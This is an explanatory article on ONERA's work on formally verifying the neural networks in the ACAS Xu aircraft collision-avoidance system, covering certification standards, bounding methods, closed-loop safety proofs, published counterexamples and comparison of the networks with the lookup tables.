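# ONERA's research on formal verification and robustness of neural networks

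## ONERA, aircraft certification and the neural collision-avoidance problem

ONERA is the French national aerospace research centre. The government set it up in 1946 to restart aeronautical research after the war, and it still works under the Ministry of the Armed Forces. It has about 2,000 staff and gets half its budget from public subsidy. It is best known for its wind tunnels, but its information-processing department in Toulouse employs computer scientists who prove that software does what it should. Since about 2020, some of them have worked on the harder problem of verifying neural networks that manufacturers would like to install in aircraft.

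A neural network is a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps. Training on examples sets its coefficients, called weights, whereas a programmer writes the logic of an ordinary program. Formally verifying a network means proving that its output has a stated property for every input in a stated set, while testing covers only the inputs tried.

Formal proof was already familiar in Toulouse. ONERA's *Formal verification of high-dimensional Machine Learning (ML)*, an internship notice for spring 2025, credits formal methods with improving certification in past aerospace projects. One line of work is model checking, which automatically explores a model of a system to show that it can never enter an unwanted state. This work continues with a doctorate that ONERA is offering from October 2026, *Fiabilisation du model checking par preuves formelles et génération de certificats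 vérifiables*, on making model checkers produce a certificate with each verdict that a separate program can check. Another line of work concerns the assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. In *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues trace its use in aeronautical certification partly to papers by Frédéric Boniol of ONERA from 2019 and 2020.

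Claire Pagetti co-wrote most of the neural-network studies. Her ONERA colleagues include Xavier Pucel and Kevin Delmas, who also works on monitors that check a network while it runs. Three doctoral students did much of the detailed work: Arthur Clavière on the collision-avoidance controller together with the aircraft's motion, Noémie Cohen on networks that find a runway in a camera image, and Iryna De Albuquerque Silva on turning a trained network into C code with a predictable running time.

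Much of this happened inside CertifAI, a research chair at ANITI, the Toulouse institute for artificial intelligence. ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023) lists members from ONERA, the public laboratories LAAS and IRIT, Airbus, and the software firm CS Group. The chair's modest stated aim is a development process that provides "some of the evidences required by certification". Several of the tools came from outside ONERA, including DecoMon, an open-source Airbus library developed by Mélanie Ducoffe.

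### What an applicant must show

Before an aircraft system enters service, its maker has to convince an authority, in Europe the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that the design meets the regulations. Applicants normally do this by following recognised standards. ARP4754A governs the system as a whole: engineers write down what it must do, choose an architecture and pass requirements down to individual items of hardware and software. DO-178C then governs the software items. (A revision, ARP4754B, now exists, and SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) supplies extra explanation of it. Perotto and colleagues still cite the older text.)

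The amount of work required depends on how serious the consequences of a failure could be. The standards define five development assurance levels, from A to E. Level A covers functions whose failure could prevent the aircraft from continuing its flight or landing safely. According to Perotto and colleagues' summary, developers must trace requirements to the executable program at level A and to the source code at levels B and C. Tests are enough at level D, and level E has no particular requirements.

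DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets an applicant use formal proof for part of this. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, stress two of the conditions. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved. A proof about source code also applies to the binary only if the applicant vouches for the compiler.

The review describes how industry meets those conditions for conventional software. Astrée proves the absence of run-time errors in C programs of a few million lines. Frama-C proves that individual functions meet their specifications, assuming that the kinds of errors Astrée rules out do not occur. CompCert, a compiler with its own machine-checked proof, ensures that these results also hold for the binary. Other analysers bound the worst-case execution time. ONERA built none of these tools, but any proof about a neural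 network has to meet the standard they set.

A trained network breaks the chain from requirement to code at its weights. A developer can trace the code, a few loops of multiplications and additions, to the layers of the network, but nobody can point to a weight and name the requirement it implements. The requirement entered through the training data, if at all. EASA (2026) similarly warns that engineers may struggle to describe the behaviour of such systems fully by passing requirements down from level to level. Urban and Miné add that training is highly non-deterministic and yields only a statistical guarantee tied to the data, which falls short of what critical software must offer.

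A new standard, being written jointly by EUROCAE, the European standards organisation for aviation equipment, and SAE International, is intended to fix this. EUROCAE numbers it ED-324 and SAE numbers it ARP6983. It would fit between the system standard and DO-178C. In ANITI's diagram, it covers defining the conditions in which the network will operate, managing data, designing and verifying the model, and checking the model once it runs on its hardware. ONERA contributes mainly to the section on implementation, through the CertifAI chair. Perotto and colleagues want the standard to resolve several problems, including how to show that training data are representative and complete, how to assess a model's robustness, and what the system should fall back on outside its safe range.

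The standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, is late. In 2024 Perotto and colleagues expected it in 2025. In August 2025 EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026 the responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and supporting reports due in June 2027.

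EASA's own rules are also unfinished. The agency published a first proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual aviation domains. The agency also issues guidance in a concept paper. In June, EASA (2026) released the third issue for comment until 12 August, extending the guidance to reinforcement learning and advanced automation. For now, an applicant with a neural network has drafts to work from. In its studies, ONERA tries to produce the kind of evidence that might satisfy a finished standard.

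### ACAS Xu and its surrogate networks

The test case for much of this work is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each second it takes in the geometry of its aircraft's encounter with an intruder and gives one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists seven inputs.

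| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading |
| v_own | speed of the aircraft itself |
| v_int | speed of the intruder |
| τ | time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation |
| a_prev | previous advisory |

The standard version uses a lookup table that stores a score for each advisory at each point of a grid, and it chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues put the table's size at over 2 GB and ANITI puts it at 4 GB. Designers worry about finding that much memory in certified avionics hardware.

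Researchers at Stanford therefore trained 45 surrogate networks to reproduce the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine fixed values of τ. Each network takes the other five inputs, passes them through six hidden layers of 50 units and returns five scores. Each has 13,305 weights and biases, for a total of just under 600,000. At four bytes each, these take up about 2.4 MB, consistent with the published figure of less than 3 MB.

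The networks also give an answer between grid points, where the table has no entry, and Katz and colleagues report that this sometimes makes them better than the table. It also makes them hard to certify. Earlier versions of the system went through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a bad advisory at some point between those tested. ACAS Xu is still a relatively easy test case because it has only a handful of inputs, the networks are tiny, and the table specifies what they should do. A network that looks for a runway in an image has no such table. ONERA and its partners later kept part of the ACAS Xu table as a safety net for regions where a network might disagree with it.

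### Bounding every output at once

The only non-linear function in the ACAS Xu networks is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without it, each network would reduce to a single linear formula and would be easy to verify.

Most verification questions about such a network concern the outputs it can produce from a box, a set of inputs defined by one interval for each variable. Abstract interpretation computes a set guaranteed to contain every possible output, and perhaps some impossible ones. If this over-approximation lies entirely within the acceptable range, the property holds. If it does not, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the values outside that range. The method is therefore sound but not complete, since a complete method can decide every case.

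A toy network with two inputs and two hidden units shows where the precision goes.

```
h1 = ReLU(-x1 + 4*x2 + 5)
h2 = ReLU(3*x1 - 8*x2 + 6)
y  = 0.5*h1 + h2 + 2
```

Let x1 range over [1, 2] and x2 over [0, 1], and suppose we want to prove that y always stays above 5. Plain interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately. The expression inside the first ReLU has a minimum of −2 + 0 + 5 = 3 and a maximum of −1 + 4 + 5 = 8, so h1 lies in [3, 8]. The expression inside the second has a minimum of 3 − 8 + 6 = 1 and a maximum of 6 − 0 + 6 = 12, so h2 lies in [1, 12]. Substituting these bounds into the last line gives y a lower bound of 1.5 + 1 + 2 = 4.5 and an upper bound of 4 + 12 + 2 = 18. The proof fails because 4.5 is below 5.

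Yet y never gets near 4.5. The first unit reaches its minimum only at x1 = 2, x2 = 0, and the second only at x1 = 1, x2 = 1, so no single input minimizes both. Reducing each unit to a pair of numbers discards the fact that both units depend on the same x1 and x2.

The cure is to keep the formulas. Both expressions are positive everywhere in the box, so both ReLUs leave them unchanged, and substitution gives

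y = 0.5(−x1 + 4x2 + 5) + (3x1 − 8x2 + 6) + 2 = 2.5x1 − 6x2 + 10.5.

The minimum is now 2.5 − 6 + 10.5 = 7, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, and the maximum is 15.5, at x1 = 2 and x2 = 0. The property holds, and the bounds are exact.

The calculation is no longer exact when the expression inside a unit is negative for some inputs in the box and positive for others. If the 6 in the second unit were a 3, for example, the expression inside it, z, would range from −2 to 9, and no single linear formula describes ReLU(z) over that range. DeepPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in 2019, encloses the unit between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, which gives h2 ≤ (9/11)(z + 2). For the lower line, DeepPoly uses either h2 ≥ 0 or h2 ≥ z, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines (here, h2 ≥ z). It then substitutes these formulas backwards,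 layer by layer, until only the inputs remain.

For the altered network, that gives y ≥ 2.5x1 − 6x2 + 7.5, so y ≥ 4. Plain intervals would have given y ≥ 3.5. The true minimum is 5.5, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.75, so "y is above 5" is again true, but neither bound is high enough to prove it. A user can split the box into smaller ones and repeat the analysis, which takes more computing, and several of the ONERA studies do so.

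### Exact solvers and what they cost

A solver gives a definite answer. It searches the box for a counterexample, an input with y ≤ 5, and splits each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative into two cases. In the altered toy network, y is linear in both cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, and its minimum in each is 5.5. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property is proved.

One doubtful unit makes two cases and n of them make up to 2ⁿ, which for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network is a number of 91 digits. Clever solvers avoid most of these cases, but there is a limit to what cleverness can guarantee. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding such properties for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, since one only has to run the network on it. For the hard direction they turned 3-SAT, a standard problem of logic, into a network question. In 3-SAT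 one asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three conditions by "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes a clause:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

which equals 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 if none does. Add up n such clauses, and the output can reach n exactly when the whole list has a solution. A method that settled every ReLU query in polynomial time would therefore settle 3-SAT in polynomial time too, and nobody has one.

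The theorem concerns the worst case, and Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, relies on ordinary cases being easier. It represents each unit by two variables, the value before the ReLU and the value after, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU relation. Starting from a trial assignment, it repairs one violation at a time with the steps of the simplex method, the classical algorithm for linear constraints. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Each split also tightens the bounds on other units, and splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

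Reluplex could verify properties of the ACAS Xu networks, but slowly. For 41 networks, it proved a bound on the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower; it ran out of time on the other four. It also proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder straight ahead. One proof about a single network took 50 hours. In another case, Reluplex found a counterexample, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, confirming a discrepancy already suspected from simulations. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is much faster. Urban and Miné report that it verified each of the ACAS Xu benchmarks within an hour.

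Reluplex is exact (sound and complete) for real numbers, but the program computes with rounded ones. It checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations when the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. Urban and Miné find the same limitation in complete methods generally. This matters for certification because aviation practice expects soundness to cover floating-point arithmetic too.

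A larger limitation, which faster solvers do not remove, is that every property above concerns one network at one moment. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a succession of advisories, with both aircraft moving in between and the system switching among the 45 networks as the previous advisory and τ change. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the networks' advice keeps the aircraft apart.

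## Proofs about the whole collision-avoidance system

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer, who had both worked on Reluplex, soon took up that question for simpler controllers. They studied the closed loop, in which the controller and the moving aircraft affect each other over time. The real ACAS X systems were not all public, so they built two open-source imitations. One of them, HorizontalCAS, gives turn advisories like ACAS Xu, but its 40 networks have layers half as wide, and it assumes fixed speeds of 200 ft/s for the drone that carries it and 185 ft/s for the intruder.

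The researchers divided the space of possible encounters into 74.1 million cells and used ReluVal, a verification tool, to find every advisory the networks might give in each cell. That took 227 hours of processor time. They then used reachability analysis, which computes every state a system can enter from given starting states. They worked out which cells the aircraft could enter after each second, until the set stopped changing. The two aircraft never came closer than 1,046 ft, and a near mid-air collision means less than 500 ft, so HorizontalCAS was safe for all future time.

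A slight error in the turn rates broke the proof. Even after retraining the networks to alert more readily, Julian and Kochenderfer could allow an error of only 0.2 degrees per second either way, and they could not prove safety at all when the intruder was as fast as the drone. The proof for VerticalCAS, which tells a pilot to climb or descend, allowed much larger errors. But it failed with a three-second pilot delay, because the networks kept reversing their advice while the pilot was still following the old advice. Blocking repeated reversals restored the proof.

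### Why verify the system and not the network

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), Arthur Clavière and Eric Asselin of Collins Aerospace, Christophe Garion of ISAE-SUPAERO and Claire Pagetti of ONERA applied the closed-loop approach to the ACAS Xu networks themselves. The paper appeared at a workshop in 2021.

Clavière and colleagues try to prove directly that the intruder never comes within 500 ft. This requirement on the whole system is easy to state, but engineers cannot pass it down to a network whose only specification is a set of training examples, a familiar problem in certification. They therefore make no claim about whether any individual network is correct.

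They criticized Julian and Kochenderfer's method for exploring the whole state space, including states that no encounter can lead to, and for checking positions only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 1,300 ft/s cross a circle 1,000 ft wide in less than 0.8 seconds, so a direct hit could occur between two checks.

### One second of flight

No algorithm can decide every safety question of this kind when the motion is non-linear, so Clavière and colleagues compute an over-approximation. It is made up of boxes of aircraft states, each paired with the advisory in force. One pair describes an intruder 8,000 to 8,500 ft ahead and up to 20 ft to the left, flying almost straight at the drone, while the drone flies on under a "clear of conflict" advisory. Each box is paired with an advisory because the advisory determines how the drone turns and which network runs next.

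The controller runs once a second, and for each pair the analysis of that second goes as follows.

1. DynIBEX, a tool for validated simulation, solves the equations of motion for the whole box at once, with guaranteed bounds on the numerical error. It produces one box that encloses every state during the second and a smaller one that encloses the states at its end. Clavière and colleagues divide the second into ten steps to keep these boxes tight.
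2. The advisory in force selects one of five networks. Interval arithmetic converts the intruder's position at the start of the second into the distance and direction that the network expects.
3. ReluVal computes an interval for each of the five scores. Where it can, it carries formulas in the inputs through the layers, which is what tightened the bounds for the toy network.
4. The controller picks the advisory with the lowest score, so the analysis keeps every advisory that could have the lowest. Suppose "strong left" scores between 0.1 and 0.3, "weak left" between 0.2 and 0.5, and the other three above 0.6. Both left turns remain possible and the others drop out.

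Each remaining advisory then forms a new pair with the box at the end of the one-second step. The new advisory takes effect at that point, one second after the controller sampled the position, because a real controller needs time to compute.

If all five advisories stayed possible every second, one pair would become 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, after 20 seconds. Clavière and colleagues therefore limited the number of pairs. When there are too many, the program finds the two boxes with the same advisory whose centres are closest and replaces them with the smallest box that contains both. It never merges boxes with different advisories, so the limit must be at least five, which is the value they used. With this limit, the running time grows in proportion to the number of seconds, but the boxes are looser.

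The soundness proof is by induction over one-second steps. The first boxes contain every starting state. Suppose the boxes at some second contain every state that a real encounter could have reached by then. DynIBEX encloses the encounter's motion for the next second, and ReluVal's intervals contain its true scores, so its true next advisory is among those kept. One of the new boxes therefore contains the encounter's state a second later. Merging only makes boxes larger, so no state is lost. If no box touches the 500 ft circle at any time, no real encounter in the model does either.

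### Twelve days of computing

The experiment covers a narrow class of encounters. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, so five of the 45 networks are enough. The drone flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s, and the intruder never turns. The drone first detects the intruder at 8,000 ft, while the current advisory is "clear of conflict". The analysis covers 20 seconds of flight and stops following the intruder once it leaves the 8,000 ft circle.

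Clavière and colleagues divided that circle into 629 arcs of 80 ft and the intruder's possible headings into 316 slices of 0.01 radians, which makes 198,764 starting cells. They had to divide the circle because a single box around it would also contain the drone at its centre and count as a collision from the start. Smaller cells also give tighter bounds, and separate processors can work on them. When the analysis failed on a cell, the program halved the cell in each of three dimensions and tried the eight pieces, repeating this at most once more.

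After about 12 days on a 24-core machine, the analysis had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The formula for this coverage is

c = (100 / K) × (n₀ + n₁/8 + n₂/64),

where K is the number of original cells and n₀, n₁ and n₂ count the cells proved safe after no split, one split and two splits. Suppose there are 10 cells and the analysis proves 8 at once. The other two split into 16 pieces, of which it proves 8. Those 8 pieces add up to one whole cell, so the coverage is 9 out of 10, or 90%.

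The figure is a share of the starting cells, all weighted equally. It is not the probability of a safe flight, so it can't show whether the system meets a requirement such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Some cells were also easy to prove safe, because the drone is the faster aircraft and an intruder that starts directly behind it drops out of range at once, whatever its heading. The analysis excludes headings that point out of the circle, so it does not cover a drone slowly overtaking an aircraft ahead.

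Encounters were harder to verify when the intruder approached from the front left or front right. Coverage there was around 75%, compared with 85% to 100% elsewhere. A 500 ft stretch of the circle took about 14 hours to analyse there, compared with 17 minutes or less elsewhere. The map of results was roughly symmetrical between left and right, as it should be. Clavière and colleagues suggest using the map to choose new training data, or to switch to a more robust controller when an encounter begins in an unproved cell.

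An unproved cell is not necessarily unsafe, because the over-approximation may include states that touch the collision circle but that no aircraft would reach. The paper reports no actual collision among the remaining 9.7% and leaves a search for unsafe trajectories to future work.

A few of those starting states are unsafe whatever the networks advise. An intruder dead ahead on the opposite course meets the drone about 6.2 seconds after detection. The first advisory takes effect after one second, and in the remaining 5.2 seconds a strong turn carries the drone about 490 ft sideways, short of the 500 ft it needs. No controller limited to these advisories could therefore have passed this test completely. But only encounters very close to head-on fail for this reason, so they account for almost none of the gap. For most of the 9.7%, the analysis cannot determine whether the starting states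 are safe.

### Comparing the available tools

Clavière turned the method into a tool called SAMBA. The team, joined by Laura Altieri-Sambartolomé of Collins Aerospace, then tested it against two other tools. The full study is the 2022 conference paper *Verification of machine learning based cyber-physical systems*. A French summary is in *Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques* (Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues, 2022).

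| Tool | Approach | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| VENMAS | exact, by integer linear programming | handles only linear motion and slows down badly over long horizons |
| NNV | over-approximation with shapes more flexible than boxes | spends most of its time on the aircraft's motion |
| SAMBA | over-approximation with looser sets and shortcuts to save time | less precise |

The three case studies were ACAS Xu, a vertical collision-avoidance system called VCAS, and a pole balanced on a moving cart. From these the team made 225 verification problems, each with one starting state, some uncertainty around it and a time limit. They varied the difficulty by including some problems in which the system would come to harm unless the controller acted, and others in which it would stay safe without any action.

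At least one tool solved 219 of the 225 problems, or 97.3%. This does not show an improvement over the earlier 90.3%, because each problem covered only the neighbourhood of one starting state, and nobody tried to cover a whole circle of them. VENMAS could not handle ACAS Xu or the cart. The other two tools each did better in some cases. On VCAS, NNV was faster because its tighter sets ruled out more advisories, which left fewer branches to follow.

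NNV unexpectedly spent 95% of its time on the motion of the aircraft and only 5% on the networks, so the faster network solvers that much of the verification field works on would barely speed it up. The team also found that the closed-loop approach takes far more computation than analysing a network alone, though it doesn't require a specification for the network.

Clavière defended his doctoral thesis on 17 July 2023, with Pagetti as director and Asselin as co-director. According to ISAE-SUPAERO's *Soutenance de thèse* (2023), the thesis combined SAMBA, the model behind it and the comparison of tools, and added a procedure for choosing the best tool for a given problem. The other half dealt with proving that the networks correctly approximate the controller they replace. Its methods apply only to controllers that choose from a fixed list of commands using fully connected ReLU networks.

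### Collisions in the same networks

In the same year as the comparison, Bak and Tran (2022), two researchers in the United States, tried to prove that the ACAS Xu networks could not steer a drone into a collision at any speed or distance in the range they were trained for. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* instead showed that such collisions were possible.

They worked backwards from every way two aircraft can be within 500 ft of each other. They divided these situations into 1,267,200 cases and computed, in one-second steps back in time, where the aircraft must have been. If this led to a point where the intruder was still out of range, they had found a collision that the controller failed to prevent. They rounded each input to a grid before running the networks, so they only had to run them on a finite number of grid points instead of reasoning about their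 internals over infinitely many states.

Because the rounded controller differs from the original, Bak and Tran replayed each suspicious encounter without rounding. They usually found the first confirmed collision in less than a minute, and they describe four collisions in detail.

- The drone flies at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The networks command a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the drone is too slow to get clear.
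- The drone, at 114 ft/s, has already cleared the path of an intruder coming up behind it at 1,100 ft/s. The networks turn it back into that path. Without them there would have been no collision.
- The drone flies at 964 ft/s and the intruder at 1,198 ft/s, with 75 seconds to go before they lose vertical separation. The networks hold a right turn for too long.
- The intruder flies at only 390 ft/s and the drone at 111 ft/s. After more than two minutes the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. The two values mean the same direction, but to a network they are inputs at opposite ends of the scale.

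The second case is the most damaging for a certification argument. Designers often judge a collision-avoidance system by how much it reduces collisions over many simulated encounters, and a system can do well on that measure while causing some collisions itself. Random simulation also rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, as many as the networks' developers had simulated, and found an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft were at the same altitude and about one collision per 14 batches when they were at different altitudes.

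These findings sound like a refutation of the Toulouse proof, but the two studies barely overlap.

| | Clavière and colleagues | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|
| Drone's speed | 700 ft/s | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder's speed | 600 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Altitude | equal | equal or converging |
| Encounter begins | at 8,000 ft | beyond 60,760 ft |
| Intruder's path | straight | straight |
| Sensors and turns | perfect | perfect |
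| Check for collision | at every instant | once a second |
| Outcome | 90.3% of starting states proved safe | collisions found |

The two results would contradict each other only if a collision started from one of the proved cells, with the drone at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s. None of the four published cases has those speeds, and in all four the intruder is faster than the drone, so the results can both be right. Bak and Tran do rule out the general claim that these networks keep aircraft apart wherever they were trained to operate. An applicant could use the proof by Clavière and colleagues only with its speeds and detection range as operating limits, and would need many more such proofs to cover a useful range of conditions.

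Bak and Tran also proved in 32 minutes that the controller with rounded inputs is safe for every intruder speed when the drone's speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. This covers far more situations than the 12-day computation, but it applies only to the rounded version and only at whole seconds. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 ft/s cross the collision circle in half a second, so a collision could occur between checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets slightly would extend the analysis to the times between whole seconds.

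Their title limits the finding to an early prototype. The finding does not show that the standard ACAS Xu, which uses tables, is unsafe, and they did not check whether the original table would have given the same bad advice.

### Since then

Progress on closed-loop verification appears to have slowed. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed eight test problems of increasing difficulty. The easiest has uncertainty only in the intruder's position, while the hardest covers all positions, headings and speeds at once, which they judged to be beyond existing tools. They also suggested harder versions with turning intruders, noisy sensors and delayed manoeuvres, all of which a real drone would meet. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer have since developed VerSAILLE, a general method that builds on existing proofs from control theory to prove neural controllers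 safe over unlimited time. This would remove the 20-second horizon, but it requires a provably safe design.

Published work from 2025 and 2026 seems to contain no new closed-loop proof for the ACAS Xu networks. They remain a standard test, but are mostly verified one at a time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) included 186 problems about them, each concerning the output of one network at one moment, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. *Verification of Neural Network mechanisms of ACAS-Xu*, by Boniol at ISAE-SUPAERO, describes an ongoing doctoral project on better ways to compress and verify the system.

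Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) at DLR, the German aerospace centre, argue instead for guaranteeing that the controller always gives the same advisory as the lookup table. It would then only remain to establish that the table itself is safe. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites an evaluation of tools for collision avoidance that found none both complete and scalable.

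## Comparing the networks with the tables, region by region

The proposal to guarantee agreement with the lookup table originated in Toulouse. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) sought to compress the ACAS Xu tables with neural networks while keeping the system safe and certifiable. Pagetti and Clavière were among the ten authors. The study came out of a workgroup of specialists in AI, embedded systems and certification that started in 2019. In *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, Pagetti (2022) calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" for such an exercise, because the network imitates something with a "golden truth".

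The closed-loop study used no specification for the network, but this comparison uses the table as one. The table is part of the published ACAS Xu standard, so a controller that always gave the table's advisory could in principle rely on the standard's existing acceptance.

### Agreement on a box

To compare network and table between grid points as well, Damour and colleagues cut the input space into boxes whose edges lie at the table's grid values. A box in three variables has eight corners and a box in five variables has 32, and each corner is an entry in the table. For a box b, let T(b) be the set of advisories that the table gives at the corners, and N(b) the set of advisories that the network can give anywhere inside. The network passes on the box if

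N(b) ⊆ T(b).

On 87% of the boxes, all corners have the same advisory, and the network must give that advisory everywhere in the box. The other boxes lie on a border between advisories. If some corners have "clear of conflict" and the rest "weak left", the network may give either advisory at any point of the box, but never a right turn.

### From DeepPoly to the safety net

The 2021 study covered only cases where both aircraft are at the same altitude (τ = 0), the drone flies at 438 ft/s and the intruder flies at 414 ft/s. The remaining variables, distance, direction and heading, make 304,000 boxes. The team then worked in three steps for each set of networks.

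1. DeepPoly bounds the network's scores over every box. If no advisory outside T(b) can have the lowest score, the box passes. Otherwise it remains undecided. This took about a quarter of an hour.
2. Reluplex, or another exact solver called Planet, searches each undecided box for an input on which the network gives an advisory outside T(b). This took 48 to 63 hours.
3. Any box still without a proof goes into the safety net, along with the table entries for it.

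DeepPoly quickly settled boxes where the scores are far apart. The scores are close together mainly where ACAS Xu orders a turn, so most of the exact solvers' running time went to these encounters, which matter most.

In flight, a small check module works out each second which box the aircraft is in. If the box is in the safety net, the controller reads the table extract, and otherwise it runs the network. A failed proof therefore costs memory and not safety. The verification tools have to be sound, but they can give up on as many boxes as the hardware has room for. (Soundness is still a real condition here, since Reluplex doesn't strictly guarantee it for rounded arithmetic.)

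Damour and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the whole table because they wanted the networks to memorize it. Testing on the training data would be bad practice almost anywhere else. Memorizing the table was still difficult because some scores below 5,000 ft jump from 0 to 15,000, and small networks reproduce such jumps badly.

### Training networks that are cheap to verify

In November 2023 ANITI published results for four kinds of training, using boxes with three variables and boxes with five. The three-variable boxes are the 304,000 from the earlier study. The five-variable boxes also let both speeds vary. The table has 12 values for each speed, which form 11 intervals, so there are 304,000 × 11 × 11, or about 36.8 million, five-variable boxes.

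| Training | Time, 3 variables | Boxes passed | Time, 5 variables | Boxes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original Stanford networks | 5 days | 254,670 (84%) | over a year | not finished |
| adversarial | 17 hours | 286,023 (94%) | 29 days | 34,352,549 (93.4%) |
| "corner" | 32 hours | 272,212 (90%) | over a month | not finished |
| Lipschitz-constrained (deel-lip) | 26 minutes | 280,000 (92%) | 3 days | 34,173,698 (92.9%) |

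The choice of training changed the computation needed for the proof by a factor of more than 200, on the same boxes and for the same property. The difference comes from how steeply the networks' scores change. If the scores vary widely within a box, the bounds on different advisories overlap and DeepPoly can't separate them. Many ReLU units also switch between positive and negative inside the box, which gives an exact solver more cases to check. Both problems occur less often in a flatter network.

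Adversarial training flattens a network indirectly. For each training example, the program searches nearby for an input on which the network does badly, and trains the network on that input too. The network learns to keep its output nearly constant around each grid point, which is close to what the box property requires. This would explain why it passes the check on more boxes and does so faster.

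A Lipschitz constraint limits the network's steepness by fixing a constant L such that moving the input by a distance d changes a score by at most L × d. Suppose L is 1 and every point of a box lies within 0.05 of its centre. If "strong left" scores 0.10 at the centre and every other advisory scores at least 0.25, then "strong left" scores at most 0.15 throughout the box and the others at least 0.20. One run of the network at the centre therefore proves that "strong left" has the lowest score everywhere in the box. If L were 10, the scores could change by up to 0.5 within the box, so the same run would not prove which advisory scores lowest.

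The constrained networks lose some accuracy. They fail on about 179,000 more of the five-variable boxes than the adversarially trained networks do, but need 26 fewer days of computing. Newer solvers are much faster than Reluplex and would probably narrow the difference in computing time.

An average over all boxes makes the original networks look better than they are, because beyond 10,000 ft the table gives "clear of conflict" 95% of the time, which is easy to learn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026), a study from ISAE-SUPAERO and ONERA, compared five of the original networks with the tables at individual grid points. The networks agreed with the tables at 92% to 99% of the points where the table gives "clear of conflict", but at only 57% to 70% of the points where it orders a turn. Part of this gap may come from the tables,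 since the networks imitate an early prototype and the ACAS Xu standard dates from December 2020.

### How much memory the networks save

Damour and colleagues report that the 45 original networks take up 150 MB, but the networks' parameter count implies 2.4 MB, which is also the figure Clavière (2020) gives in *Safety of NN Controlled Systems*. At 150 MB, each network would have more than 800,000 parameters instead of 13,305. The larger figure may include saved training files, or it may be an error in the units.

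The safety net is far bigger than the networks. Storing a five-variable box takes ten numbers, a lower and an upper bound for each variable, or 40 bytes. The Lipschitz-constrained networks leave 2.61 million boxes unproved, and listing them takes 104 MB, not counting the table entries. The adversarially trained networks would need 97 MB.

Published figures for the safety net are no more consistent. Christensen and colleagues quote 162 kB and 39 kB from the 2021 study. At 24 bytes for a three-variable box, these correspond to 6,750 and 1,625 failed boxes, whereas the best networks of 2023 failed on about 18,000. Boniol and colleagues, citing Clavière's thesis, give a total of about 65 MB for the networks and safety net with one table variable fixed. The figures describe different networks and slices of the table, and only those that let the speeds vary are much help in judging a usable system.

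Boniol and colleagues give a size of 944 MB for each of the five tables, or 4.7 GB in total. Fixing τ at one of its ten values leaves about 470 MB, so the 104 MB safety net reduces storage by a factor of less than five. A more compact encoding could take only 4.6 MB, because the boxes lie on a fixed grid and a single bit could mark each of the 36.8 million boxes as passed or failed.

An even simpler option, which requires neither a network nor a proof, is to drop the scores and store only the winning advisory at each grid point. The slice has about 45 million grid points, so at one byte each this takes about 45 MB, less than half the size of the list of failed boxes.

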